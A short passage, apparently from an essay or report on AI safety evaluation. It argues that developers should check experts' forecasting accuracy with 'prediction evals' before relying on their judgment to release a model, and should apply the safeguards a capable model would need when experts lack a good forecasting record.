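Developers need experts to identify routes to harm, but they should test experts' predictions before relying on those experts to release a model. Goemans and colleagues mention "prediction evals", which measure how well someone forecasts a model's results under untested conditions. Before a calibration, each expert could estimate the chance that each model will pass each task. If an expert's forecasts are accurate, their judgment of how the stand-in differs from the target step deserves more weight. If the experts have no forecasting record, or a poor one, the developer should apply the safeguards that a capable model would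 need.
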